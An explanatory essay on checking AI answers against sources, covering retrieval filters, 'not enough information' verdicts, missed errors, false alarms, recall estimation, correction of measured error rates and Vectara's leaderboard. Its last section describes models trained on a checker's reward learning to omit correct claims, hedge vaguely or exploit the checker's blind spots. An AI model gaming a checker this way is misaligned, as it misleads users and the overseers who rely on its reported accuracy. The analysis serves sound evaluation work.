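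Favouring recent documents in the search takes fewer resources. When the dates were accurate, the share of right answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes removing outdated studies from the search or giving them less weight. Removal is riskier because an old rule may still be in force.

A filter can also restrict the search to the right document or section. Masimov and colleagues, who traced 37 of 606 flags to mismatched guideline versions, could filter this way because each test question was labeled with its guideline and section. Without such labels, a program has to predict the right document or section, and a wrong prediction excludes the evidence from the search.

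Other tools examine the source before anyone relies on it. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) looks up each cited paper in scholarly databases and classifies the citation as exact, slightly wrong or invented, with 88.9% accuracy. This catches invented sources but not real ones that are wrong. To counter fabricated evidence, Wan and colleagues had another model infer what the evidence was meant to achieve and issue a warning. This consistently reduced belief in the false claims but requires an extra model call.

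### The "cannot tell" verdict

A checker can process the whole of a one-page leaflet and establish that it doesn't mention a reading room. But when the checker gets only eight passages from a collection of millions and none mentions the room, the search may have missed the right passage. A third verdict lets the checker separate claims that the evidence doesn't settle from claims that it contradicts.

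Models answer "not enough information" too often when the evidence is good. With the small collection, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker gave this verdict on 34 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The judging model had received all the annotated evidence for 33 of them, and in 15 cases it had given the verdict itself. In one of those cases, the evidence described a film as science fiction, but the model did not count this as evidence that the film wasn't horror.

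In the other 18 cases, the model had reached a different verdict and a validation rule had replaced it. These rules require the passages to back up the verdict. Across all 293 claims, they overturned ten correct verdicts and fixed five wrong ones. The most harmful rule checked who had said what and ran whenever a claim contained certain verbs. It treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a report of someone's words because "states" can be a verb.

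Another rule caught real contradictions in five cases, where the model's reasoning and its labels for the passages indicated that the claim was refuted but its final verdict was "supported". The rule changed each verdict to "not enough information", although using the passage labels would have given the right answer every time.

Using the third verdict whenever two models disagree can be worse. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) combined an entailment model with each of three language models in this way. The rule fixed 11, 29 and 77 of the language models' errors but overrode 133, 145 and 178 of their correct verdicts. When the two models disagreed, the language model was right 76% to 78% of the time and the entailment model only 12% to 14%.

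The effect of a wrong "not enough information" verdict also depends on what the developer does with it. On AVeriTeC, Pavlíček and colleagues' checker wrongly gave that verdict to 23 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Nineteen of these were refuted, so a developer who flags both "refuted" and "not enough information" would still catch them, and would raise false alarms only on the four supported claims. If the developer sends every "not enough information" verdict to a person, that person has to review all 23. If the developer lets those claims through, the 19 refuted ones reach the user.

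## Unsupported claims that checkers miss

Even a checker that is given the full, correct document accepts some claims that the document doesn't support. How many it accepts depends on the kind of error, and differs most between claims that the source contradicts and claims that it never mentions.

### Contradicted and absent claims

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) measured this difference on court decisions. They built their test claims in the style of the short notes in brackets that lawyers often put after a citation. These notes state what the case established, for instance that making a terroristic threat is an offence for which a judge can set bail.

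1. They collected 85 real briefs and kept 180 notes that took some legal reasoning to verify, to serve as examples of style.
2. A language model wrote up to ten supported notes for each of 85 decisions by New York's highest court, 849 in all.
3. With the whole decision in its prompt, the model then produced 1,698 claims that the decision contradicts and 849 that it doesn't mention.

Seven models each received the full decision and one claim at a time, and answered "supported", "refuted" or "not found". They didn't have to search for the relevant passage, so failing to retrieve it can't explain their mistakes. The table shows the share of each kind of unsupported claim that a model wrongly called "supported".

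| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.42% | 48.76% |

On average, the seven models accepted 4.3% of claims that the source contradicted and 15.4% of claims absent from it. Llama accounts for much of that gap, but the average for absent claims is still 9.9% without Llama. GLM-4.7 was the best of the seven at rejecting contradicted claims, but it accepted absent claims eight times as often as contradicted ones.

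Gemini 3 Flash's lead should be treated with some caution because the same model appears to have written the claims. The labels also come from the instructions given to the writing model, and some are debatable. One "absent" claim describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the number of the traffic law section that covers this offence. Models often classified the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the description isn't in the text, but a lawyer checking the citation might not.

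### Which errors pass

**Shifted numbers.** Suppose an answer is accurate except that it gives the library 44,000 books instead of the leaflet's 40,000. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other kinds of error at Microsoft, using answers about meetings. GPT-5.2, which also served as the judge, inserted one error into each of 239 answers it had rated 4 or 5 out of 5. An error counted as caught if the rating fell to 3 or lower. The judge caught only 44 of 56 changed numbers, compared with 15 of 18 invented details, 55 of 58 reversed claims, 93 of 95 statements attributed to the wrong speaker and all 12 timing errors.

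The judge gave a rating of exactly 4 to all 20 altered answers that passed. The researchers take this as a sign that it had detected a drop in quality, though some of the originals may already have been rated 4. Flagging every answer rated 4 would have caught all 20, but it would also have flagged every correct answer rated 4.

Training may explain part of the problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which describes a checker for translated farm-machinery manuals, found that fine-tuning on altered numbers and units only partly helped the checker catch other kinds of alteration. The checker had mostly learned the particular changes in its training data rather than how to compare figures in general.

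**Softened conditions.** A court rules that evidence is "admissible if" some condition holds, and the claim changes this to "admissible regardless of" the condition. In the legal test, models labelled 97% of such claims correctly on average, probably because the change directly contradicts the ruling. Ordinary answers tend to drop conditions in less obvious ways. Of 1,049 failures that Khairy and colleagues found in meeting assistants' answers, 13.4% presented a tentative discussion as a decision, and 27.3% turned a vague remark into a confident claim. The figures show that such errors are common, but they count only the errors the judge caught, not those it missed.

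In the legal test, the models did worst on claims that named a relevant precedent the decision never cites. On average, they labelled 72% of these correctly, compared with about 80% of claims with an invented procedural detail or an argument the court never discussed. Llama labelled only 24% of the precedent claims correctly. These figures slightly overstate the problem for a source checker, because some of the wrong answers were "refuted", and a checker would still flag those claims. Searching the decision for the precedent's name would catch many of these errors without a language model.

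Looking up references in an outside database changes which citation errors are hard to detect. Khajavi and colleagues report that their tool, which looks up each reference, has an F1 of 98.3 for wholly invented papers and 81.7 for real papers cited with a wrong author, year or identifier.

**Claims that combine several passages.** Suppose one passage says that Ana Ruiz runs the Marlow Street library, and another says that the head of the Hill Road library won an award. Each half of the claim "Ana Ruiz, who runs a library, won an award" closely matches a passage, but neither passage says that Ruiz won the award. The nearest equivalents in the legal test are claims that attribute the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse. To catch the error, a model has to connect a statement with its author elsewhere in the decision. Models averaged 86% accuracy on these claims, the lowest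 for any kind of contradicted claim, and two models scored 77%. Small checkers have particular trouble with such links. On claims that require several documents, Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 74.9 for the larger MiniCheck, against 85.3 for o1.

**Paraphrased inventions.** The leaflet says that the library closed for repairs in 2019. "Storm damage forced the library to shut in 2019" reads like a paraphrase, but the leaflet doesn't mention a storm. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered single steps in chains of reasoning and asked OpenAI's o4-mini to find them. The model found 93.1% of swapped numbers and 94.9% of swapped mathematical operators, but only 81.1% of moderately reworded steps, even though rewording changes more of the text.

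Wrong numbers were the hardest errors to catch in the meeting test but among the easier ones here. A number is most of the content in a line of mathematics, while in a long summary the error may be a single digit in an otherwise correct paragraph. A ranking of error types from one kind of text may therefore not hold for another.

### Planted errors and real ones

Most of these rates come from planted errors, which, like HaluEval's invented answers, can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that decides whether to release answers drawn from a database. Its language-model checks stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, and its fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kinds they covered. But the system as a whole stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the answering model produced by itself. The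 rates for planted errors also overstate how well the system detects errors, since it withheld a third or more of the correct answers before anyone altered them.

Stronger answering models also make errors that are harder to catch, as the RAGTruth results suggested. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found the same pattern across 15 answering models and 15 checking models. Weak models' errors are easier to catch because these models contradict themselves and make other obvious mistakes.

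### What FaithBench measured

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) is a benchmark of hard cases, chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. It has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten language models. Human experts labelled the material, and most detectors had an accuracy near 50% on it.

The selection alone can produce a figure like that. Suppose two detectors are each right about 90% of 1,000 summaries, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 810 summaries and both are wrong about 10. They disagree on the other 180, where exactly one of them is right. If a benchmark keeps only those 180, the detectors' average accuracy is 50%. Two detectors that are right 99% of the time would disagree on only about 20 summaries, but their average accuracy on those 20 would also be 50%.

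FaithBench's selection was less extreme, because it kept all ten summaries of each chosen article. Some of the detectors tested on it had played no part in choosing the articles and still did badly, so the material is hard in its own right. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck a balanced accuracy of 79% to 80% on three other sets of summaries and 55.7% on FaithBench. The FaithBench figure does not show how often MiniCheck errs on summaries in general.

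FaithJudge, whose prompt includes annotated examples from the other nine summaries of the same article, did much better in 2025. With these examples, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best result without them, also from o3-mini, was 68.8%. Even with the examples, o3-mini passed 74 of the 396 summaries that had a clear error, or 19%.

That test left out 84 summaries whose only fault was an addition that is true but absent from the article. A source checker should flag those too, but FaithJudge passed 50 of them. Including them raises the share of missed summaries to 26%. FaithJudge also can't check a new article until someone has annotated other summaries of it, so it suits a leaderboard with fixed articles better than a live product. Since o3-mini is nearly two years old, its 84% isn't a good guide to what current models could do with the same examples.

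### Estimating how many errors pass

Missed errors are harder to count than false alarms. False alarms are all among the flagged claims, while missed errors are scattered among the accepted ones, which are usually much more numerous and which nobody has a reason to recheck. To estimate how many errors were missed, someone has to compare a random sample of accepted claims with the source, preferably without knowing the checker's verdicts.

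Take a checker that processes 10,000 claims and flags 1,000, of which reviewers confirm 400 as unsupported. It passes the other 9,000. A reviewer checks 300 of those at random and finds three unsupported claims, a rate of 1%. The estimates are then:

missed errors = 9,000 × 3/300 = 90

recall = 400 / (400 + 90) = 82%

Three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the checker may have missed between 19 and 260 errors, and its recall may be between 61% and 96%. The interval was similarly wide in a real case, where an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims in the cardiology system. Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% were wrong, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

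If the reviewer finds no errors, the rate still isn't zero. When a share p of the accepted claims is unsupported, the chance that n random ones are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the reviewer finds no unsupported claims in a sample of 300, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the accepted claims are unsupported. In the example, up to 90 of the 9,000 accepted claims could still be missed errors, which would put recall as low as 82%. To be equally confident that recall is at least 95%, the reviewer would have to limit the missed errors to 21, which takes a sample of nearly 1,300 with no unsupported claims.

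Reviewers who save time by checking only the claims that barely passed can miss most of the remaining errors. In the Leiden counts, Mulakkayala and colleagues' checker missed 171 errors at its threshold of 0.50, and 108 of them had a P(support) of 0.90 or more. Checking every claim between 0.50 and 0.90 would have found only the other 63. Reviewers can sample the doubtful claims more heavily, as long as they weight each group by its real size in the estimate.

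Some evaluations avoid reviewing accepted claims by pooling the errors that several checkers, or several runs of one checker, have flagged. Recall measured on such a pool is too high because the pool leaves out every error that no checker flagged. Suppose an answer set contains 100 errors. Checker A catches 60 and checker B catches 50, including 40 that A also caught. The pool contains 70 errors, so A's recall appears to be 60/70, or 86%, when it is really 60%.

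The overlap can help to estimate the errors outside the pool. If the two checkers' catches were independent, the total would be about:

total errors = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Here the formula gives 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which is still 25 too few. The estimate is low because both checkers tend to catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, so they overlap more than independent checkers would. Estimating from a random sample of accepted claims avoids this problem.

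### Errors outside the check

An answer can mislead by omission even when the source supports every claim in it. Suppose a trial report says that a drug halved the number of headaches but doubled the number of strokes, and the answer mentions only the headaches. The checker won't flag the omission, because it checks only the claims that the answer makes.

Khairy and colleagues had their judge rate faithfulness and completeness separately. On new meetings, answers that left out most of the details had the same average faithfulness rating as full ones, which is correct because nothing in them was false. Only the completeness rating distinguished them. To catch omissions, a developer therefore also has to check whether the answer includes the important points of the source.

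Missing information is harder for models to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave models chains of reasoning with different flaws and repeated each check five times. Models identified contradictions in 100% of the calls and hallucinations in 95.6%, but missing steps in only 28.4%. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step leaves no phrase in the text for a model to point to. These chains weren't answers with source documents, but *RCMN* (2026) found a related difficulty with public messages. Models were much less reliable at identifying how a message misleads when that depended on information it left out.

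Omissions are harder to label because not all of them matter. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a benchmark of misleading news previews, keeps only stories that readers can't interpret properly without details such as why something happened. It discards simple announcements of dates and places.

Errors can also get through because software such as OpenAI's guardrail passes text when it can't read the judging model's output. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested an untuned model on 717 true Spanish claims that had been altered to make them false. The model's replies were unreadable for 75.6% of these, compared with 42.5% of claims that were false from the start. Of its readable replies to the altered claims, 73.7% were correct. If a guardrail had passed every claim that got an unreadable reply, it would have rejected only 129 of the 717 altered claims, or 18%.

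An empty reply is even more dangerous if the checker's job is to list unsupported passages, because an empty list is also the correct output for a clean answer. When Mulakkayala and colleagues trained such a detector five times at each of two sizes, one run failed at each size. The failed smaller detector returned empty text for all 20 answers they inspected, although its training had looked normal. A developer can guard against this by counting unreadable and empty replies separately, and by regularly sending the checker a few claims known to be false.

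Combining several scores can also override a correct warning. In the database study, the judging model flagged 58 answers with a planted error in how they totalled or averaged the data, but 11 of them still passed because the other parts of the score outweighed the warning.

### Blind spots shared by generator and checker

Developers often check answers with the same model that wrote them, or a closely related one. If the model made an error because it lacked knowledge or misread the source, the checker may accept the error for the same reason.

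The most direct evidence comes from a study of medical images, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Six small models answered questions about scans, then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for differences in how readily the models accept answers and how convincing their errors are. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for the other models' errors. A model that accepts half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 89% of its own.

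Hiding the proposed answer didn't solve the problem, because when the models answered the question again from scratch, 79% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. In a loop where each model revised its answers using its own verdicts, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted after five rounds, on every dataset. It helped to reduce the answer to one specific detail that could be checked against the image, and to accept or reject the answer based on that check. Across models and datasets, a method that did this lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the answer.

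A source checker can compare the claim with written text and doesn't have to interpret a scan as these models do, so the effect may be smaller for documents. The evidence there is also less direct. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared 14 models and found that those that invented less in their own writing also tended to be better at locating invented passages. It suggests that both tasks depend on the model's memory of facts. That would produce shared blind spots, but the correlation would also appear if some models were better at everything.

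Using a different model as the checker avoids a model's preference for its own errors, but not the errors that many models share. In the legal test, all seven models got the same eight claims wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been practically zero. Some of the eight may be mislabeled, but some claims are evidently hard for every model.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, for instance by majority vote. But at least four of their seven models were wrong on 158 claims, so a majority vote would have been wrong on 4.7% of claims, compared with 3% for the best model alone. FaithJudge's developers had a similar result on FaithBench, where a vote that included o3-mini scored 80.2%, lower than o3-mini alone.

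Flagging a claim whenever any of the seven models marks it as unsupported would prevent far more misses. In the legal test, this rule would have missed at most eight of the 2,547 unsupported claims, but it would also have flagged 11% to 15% of the supported ones.

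## False alarms and what follows from acting on them

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. The system may block, delete or rewrite a correct claim. Masimov and colleagues traced this in their cardiology system, from the first flags to the final answers.

### The cardiology audit

The test had 160 questions on four European cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, so its errors arose naturally. GPT-4.1 mini split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. It flagged only claims it classified as contradicted by the passages, not claims the passages didn't address. Four search settings were each run three times, giving 1,920 checked answers.

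The checker flagged 606 claims in the first round, and the researchers examined every one by hand.

| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, contradicted by the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Checker error, since the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Claim matches a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Masimov and colleagues count only the first row as correct flags, which gives a precision of 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the search setting. The best setting searched small passages from the right guideline and section. If the checker were meant to flag everything its source doesn't support, the last two rows would also count as correct, and its precision would be 61%.

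The 606 flags cover 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were real errors. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical limits and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for instance from "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only six were citations to a part of the guideline that doesn't contain what was claimed.

Flags repeated across search settings were more reliable, but still not reliable enough to trust. Of the claims flagged under only one setting, 26% were real errors, compared with 56% of those flagged under all four.

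GPT-5.4 then served as a second judge, with the same instructions and passages. On 906 claims, including all 606 flagged ones, it agreed with the checker 74.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.505, usually considered moderate. The second judge upheld 234 of the 284 flags that were real errors, but also 113 of the 235 that were checker errors. Requiring both models to flag a claim would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, but would have missed 50 of the real errors the checker caught.

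Some of those 113 flags may have been right, because the audit didn't have a clinical expert confirm the claims labelled as checker errors. An expert did review the 62 distinct claims that the researchers had provisionally called real errors, and moved three to another category.

### How low recall can leave few errors

A single run flagged 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%, so Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times when recall matters. But each run started with a newly written answer, and a run can't flag an error that its own answer doesn't contain. The errors that a single run didn't flag therefore include both errors the checker missed and errors that weren't in that run's answer. Checking one answer three times might help less than running the whole system three times.

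The 59 errors also include only those that at least one run flagged. The 3.2% error rate from the expert's blind review of accepted claims implies that the checker also accepted about 452 wrong claims, out of 14,274. Combining this with the 284 real errors among the flags gives:

recall = 284 / (284 + 452) = 39%

The interval is wide. The number of accepted errors could be anywhere from 95 to 963, which puts recall between 23% and 75%.

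Few of the accepted claims were wrong, despite the checker's low recall, because only about 736 of the 14,880 claims (4.9%) were wrong to begin with. Without a checker, about 95.1% of the claims reaching users would have been correct, compared with 96.8% of the claims this checker accepted.

All five errors the expert found were small. For example, two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. The second judge had disputed 11 of the accepted claims. Three of those were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. These counts are low, but they support sending disputed claims to a person first.

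### What rewriting did to the answers

After the first check, GPT-5.4 received each flagged claim with the checker's reason for rejecting it, then rewrote the answer. The checker split the new version into claims and judged them. This cycle could run up to three times. Depending on the search setting, 85.2% to 95.1% of cases ended with no flagged claims, though this doesn't show that the final answers were correct.

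The next table shows what happened to the real errors and to the correct claims that the checker had flagged by mistake.

| Outcome | 59 real errors | 75 checker errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final claim correct | 38 | 18 |
| Claim weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewriting introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Claim kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Outcome varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

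Rewriting fixed almost two-thirds of the real errors, but it turned one in five wrongly flagged claims into errors. In the earlier drug example, the checker flags the correct adult dose of 10 mg because the search returns the passage about children. The writing model then changes the dose to 5 mg. If the next search returns the same passage, the checker accepts the wrong dose.

The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, of which 49 were real errors and 27 were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors, or 35%. Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a real error.

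The 1.7% is a minimum because it counts only errors that the checker still flagged at the end. It excludes the estimated 452 errors that the checker accepted in the first round. If each of those was in a different answer and survived the rewriting, they alone would affect 24% of answers.

The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction in errors, but this compares 284 *claims* at the start with 32 *answers* at the end. Counted as claims, the errors fell from 284 to 49, or about sixfold. If rewriting left the accepted errors unchanged, the total including them fell from about 736 to 501, a reduction of only about a third. This estimate depends on one expert's review of 100 claims, so the true reduction could be much larger or smaller.

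### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to act on a flag, using the 916 answers that their first detector had picked out. Their checker flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in these answers. The three methods were:

- **Deletion.** The system removed every flagged claim.
- **Substitution.** It tried to replace the claim with the source passage that shared the most words with it, and deleted the claim if the replacement failed a check.
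- **Rewriting.** A language model tried to correct the claim. If its version failed the check, the system tried substitution and then deletion.

Three language models then judged whether each complete answer contained anything unsupported.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims deleted | 0 | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
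| Judged unsupported by Qwen2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged unsupported by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged unsupported by Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content and kept the least text. Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the flagged claims, because many proposed corrections failed the check.

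The size of the improvement is much less certain. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 percentage points as measured by Qwen, 26 by Llama and four by Gemma. Qwen was also used to select the claims for deletion, so its figure probably overstates the improvement. Gemma flagged almost every answer as faulty, which left little room for improvement. The experiment also had no control that deleted the same number of claims at random. Random deletion would remove some errors too, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right claims.

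The system also edited 147 of the 176 answers (83.5%) that annotators had marked clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer in this group and cut the group's text by a quarter. Before any editing, the judges had called 74% to 98% of these answers faulty. Some of the edits may therefore have removed errors that the annotators missed, but the judges are too unreliable to show whether they did.

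The amount of text kept is also a poor measure of quality. One restaurant review contained the flagged claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." Substitution replaced it with a sentence that described the menu as scattered and overwhelming. The new sentence came from the source and counted as kept text, but it did not describe the ambiance.

### Correcting a measured error rate

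Published figures for how often a model makes unsupported claims are often just a checker's flag rate. False alarms push that rate up, and missed errors push it down. With b for the true rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the earlier formula for the share of claims flagged becomes:

flag rate = F + b × (R − F)

Solving for b gives:

true rate = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Suppose one AI model is wrong 5% of the time and another 50% of the time. Their flag rates would be:

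10% + 5% × (70% − 10%) = 13%

10% + 50% × (70% − 10%) = 40%

The second model makes ten times as many errors as the first but appears to make only three times as many. Applying the correction to the first model's flag rate gives its true error rate, (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 5%.

This judge overstates the error rate of any model that is wrong less than 25% of the time and understates it for any model that is wrong more often. In general, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true error rate is F / (F + 1 − R). Different values of R and F can also explain why the two checkers in the audit of Reddit's AI search flagged such different shares of the same claims.

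The correction is only as good as the estimates of R and F, which come from claims that people have labelled. With p for the flag rate over n claims, and with m_u unsupported and m_s supported claims in the labelled set, the approximate standard error of the corrected rate is:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + b²R(1 − R)/m_u + (1 − b)²F(1 − F)/m_s ) / (R − F)

If a developer measures the 13% flag rate on a very large number of answers but has only 100 labelled correct answers and 100 labelled wrong ones, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 0% to about 14%. With 1,000 labelled correct answers, it narrows to between 2% and 8%. Labelling more wrong answers would barely help, because when errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide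 the rest of the labelling.

A checker with low recall can make the error rate look lower than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found that its judge caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of error. If the judge never raised a false alarm, a reported error rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. The study gives this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured recall on patterns of error rather than on single turns of a conversation. According to the study, even a flag rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate, since the judge may be missing every error.

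### When the correction differs between models

When developers compare two models, measuring R and F once and using the same values for both only widens or narrows the gap between the models' flag rates. It can't change their ranking as long as R is greater than F.

The ranking of models may be wrong if the checker makes different mistakes on different models' answers. Suppose model A has a true error rate of 6% and model B has 4%. The checker catches 70% of errors from both, but its false positive rate is 3% for A and 6% for B, perhaps because B writes longer answers, which create more chances for a false alarm. The checker then flags 7.0% of A's answers and 8.6% of B's, so B ranks below A despite making fewer errors.

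Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind on exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, recall minus the false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison, a shared correction indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing a correction, but those measurements require many of the labels that sharing would have saved.

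### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, one of the organisations behind FaithJudge, publishes a widely used ranking of how often language models add unsupported content to summaries. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Each model summarises the articles, and Vectara's checker, HHEM, gives each summary as a whole a score from 0 to 1, where higher means better supported. The reported "hallucination rate" is the share of summaries that HHEM flags by scoring them below 0.5.

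When Vectara launched this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. To correct these figures, a reader needs HHEM's recall and false positive rate. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection: Commercial vs Open Source* gives its recall and balanced accuracy on summaries of meetings, from which the false positive rate follows:

F = 1 + R − 2 × balanced accuracy

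For shorter meeting documents, recall was 58.6% and balanced accuracy 77.92%, so the false-alarm rate, F, was about 2.8%. For longer ones, recall was 73.2% and balanced accuracy 86%, so F was about 1.2%. The table applies both sets of rates to the leaderboard.

| Model | Published rate | Corrected, shorter-document rates | Corrected, longer-document rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
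| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 19.4% | 17.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro's published rate is four times that of Flash-Lite. After correction, it is six or 20 times as high, depending on the set of figures used. These corrected rates are illustrations, not better estimates, because HHEM's error rates on the leaderboard's articles may differ from those on meetings and may vary from model to model. But they show that an error of one or two percentage points in F matters a great deal for the models at the top. With the first set of figures, a model with a published rate below 2.8% would get a negative corrected rate, which is a sign that those figures don't apply to it.

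The evidence on the ranking is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared an earlier version of the leaderboard's ranking of ten models with the ranking from FaithBench's human labels. That version used a weaker, open version of HHEM and put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the opposite order from the human labels, while FaithJudge did so for six. The comparison may make HHEM look worse than it is, because FaithBench's articles were chosen based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM.

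A model can also get a low rate by saying less. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate but publishes the share of articles that each model summarised, so readers can spot a model that avoids the difficult ones. Copying is harder to spot. A model that repeats sentences from the article makes no unsupported claims, even if it leaves out the main point. Vectara's prompt limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length, so a model can't copy the whole article but can still copy a few sentences.

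### Training a model to satisfy a checker

When a developer uses a checker's verdicts as a training reward, its mistakes can shape how the model writes. Suppose the model earns one point for each claim that passes and loses four for each flag. The expected reward for including a claim is:

reward = P(pass) − 4 × P(flag)

A claim is worth including only if its chance of passing is above 80%. If the checker wrongly flags 25% of a certain kind of correct claim, the expected reward for each is 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25, so training teaches the model to leave such claims out. If the checker passes 85% of a certain kind of unsupported claim, the expected reward for each is 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = +0.25, so training encourages the model to make more of them.

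Rewarding the *share* of claims that pass has a different weakness. The model can raise its score by dropping every claim except the safest one. Mulakkayala and colleagues similarly point out that, in editing, deleting more of an answer always improves a measure that counts only unsupported content.

The cardiology system faced similar pressure without any training, because it revised answers until the checker no longer flagged them. Rewriting weakened 36 of the 160 distinct claims. These included 17 of the 75 that the checker had flagged by mistake, and 11 of the 18 that were correct according to another source. The researchers had told GPT-5.4 not to hedge, since a checker can miss an error that is worded vaguely, but this instruction didn't prevent the weakening. In training, a model could learn to write vaguely from the start.

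Developers can discourage short answers by also rewarding the number of supported facts, as SAFE's F1@K does. But this also rewards adding trivial facts, so the reward needs to measure whether the answer covers what the user asked for.

Catching errors that exploit the checker's weaknesses requires a second test that doesn't share them. The Leiden system uses one such test, a search for new numbers, dates and names. Together with a second run of the judging model, this search let through 913 of 1,686 proposed rewrites. It can catch an invented date that the judging model misses, but it can't catch a false claim made entirely from words in the source. The Leiden researchers also judged the results with models from two other families, and the measured improvement was smaller with both than with the model that had done the checking.

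Even an independent checker needs new human labels after training, because the remaining errors differ from the original ones. Suppose a model's answers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the checker catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often the checker catches it, most of the remaining errors are subtle.

| | Before training | After training |
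|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 40 |
| Errors the checker catches | 55 | 12.5 |
| Recall | 55% | 28% |

The number of errors caught falls by 77%, while the actual number of errors falls by only 55%. A developer who divided the new count by the old recall would estimate that 23 errors remained, when there were 45. To get the right figure, someone has to label a sample of the trained model's answers and measure the checker's recall again.
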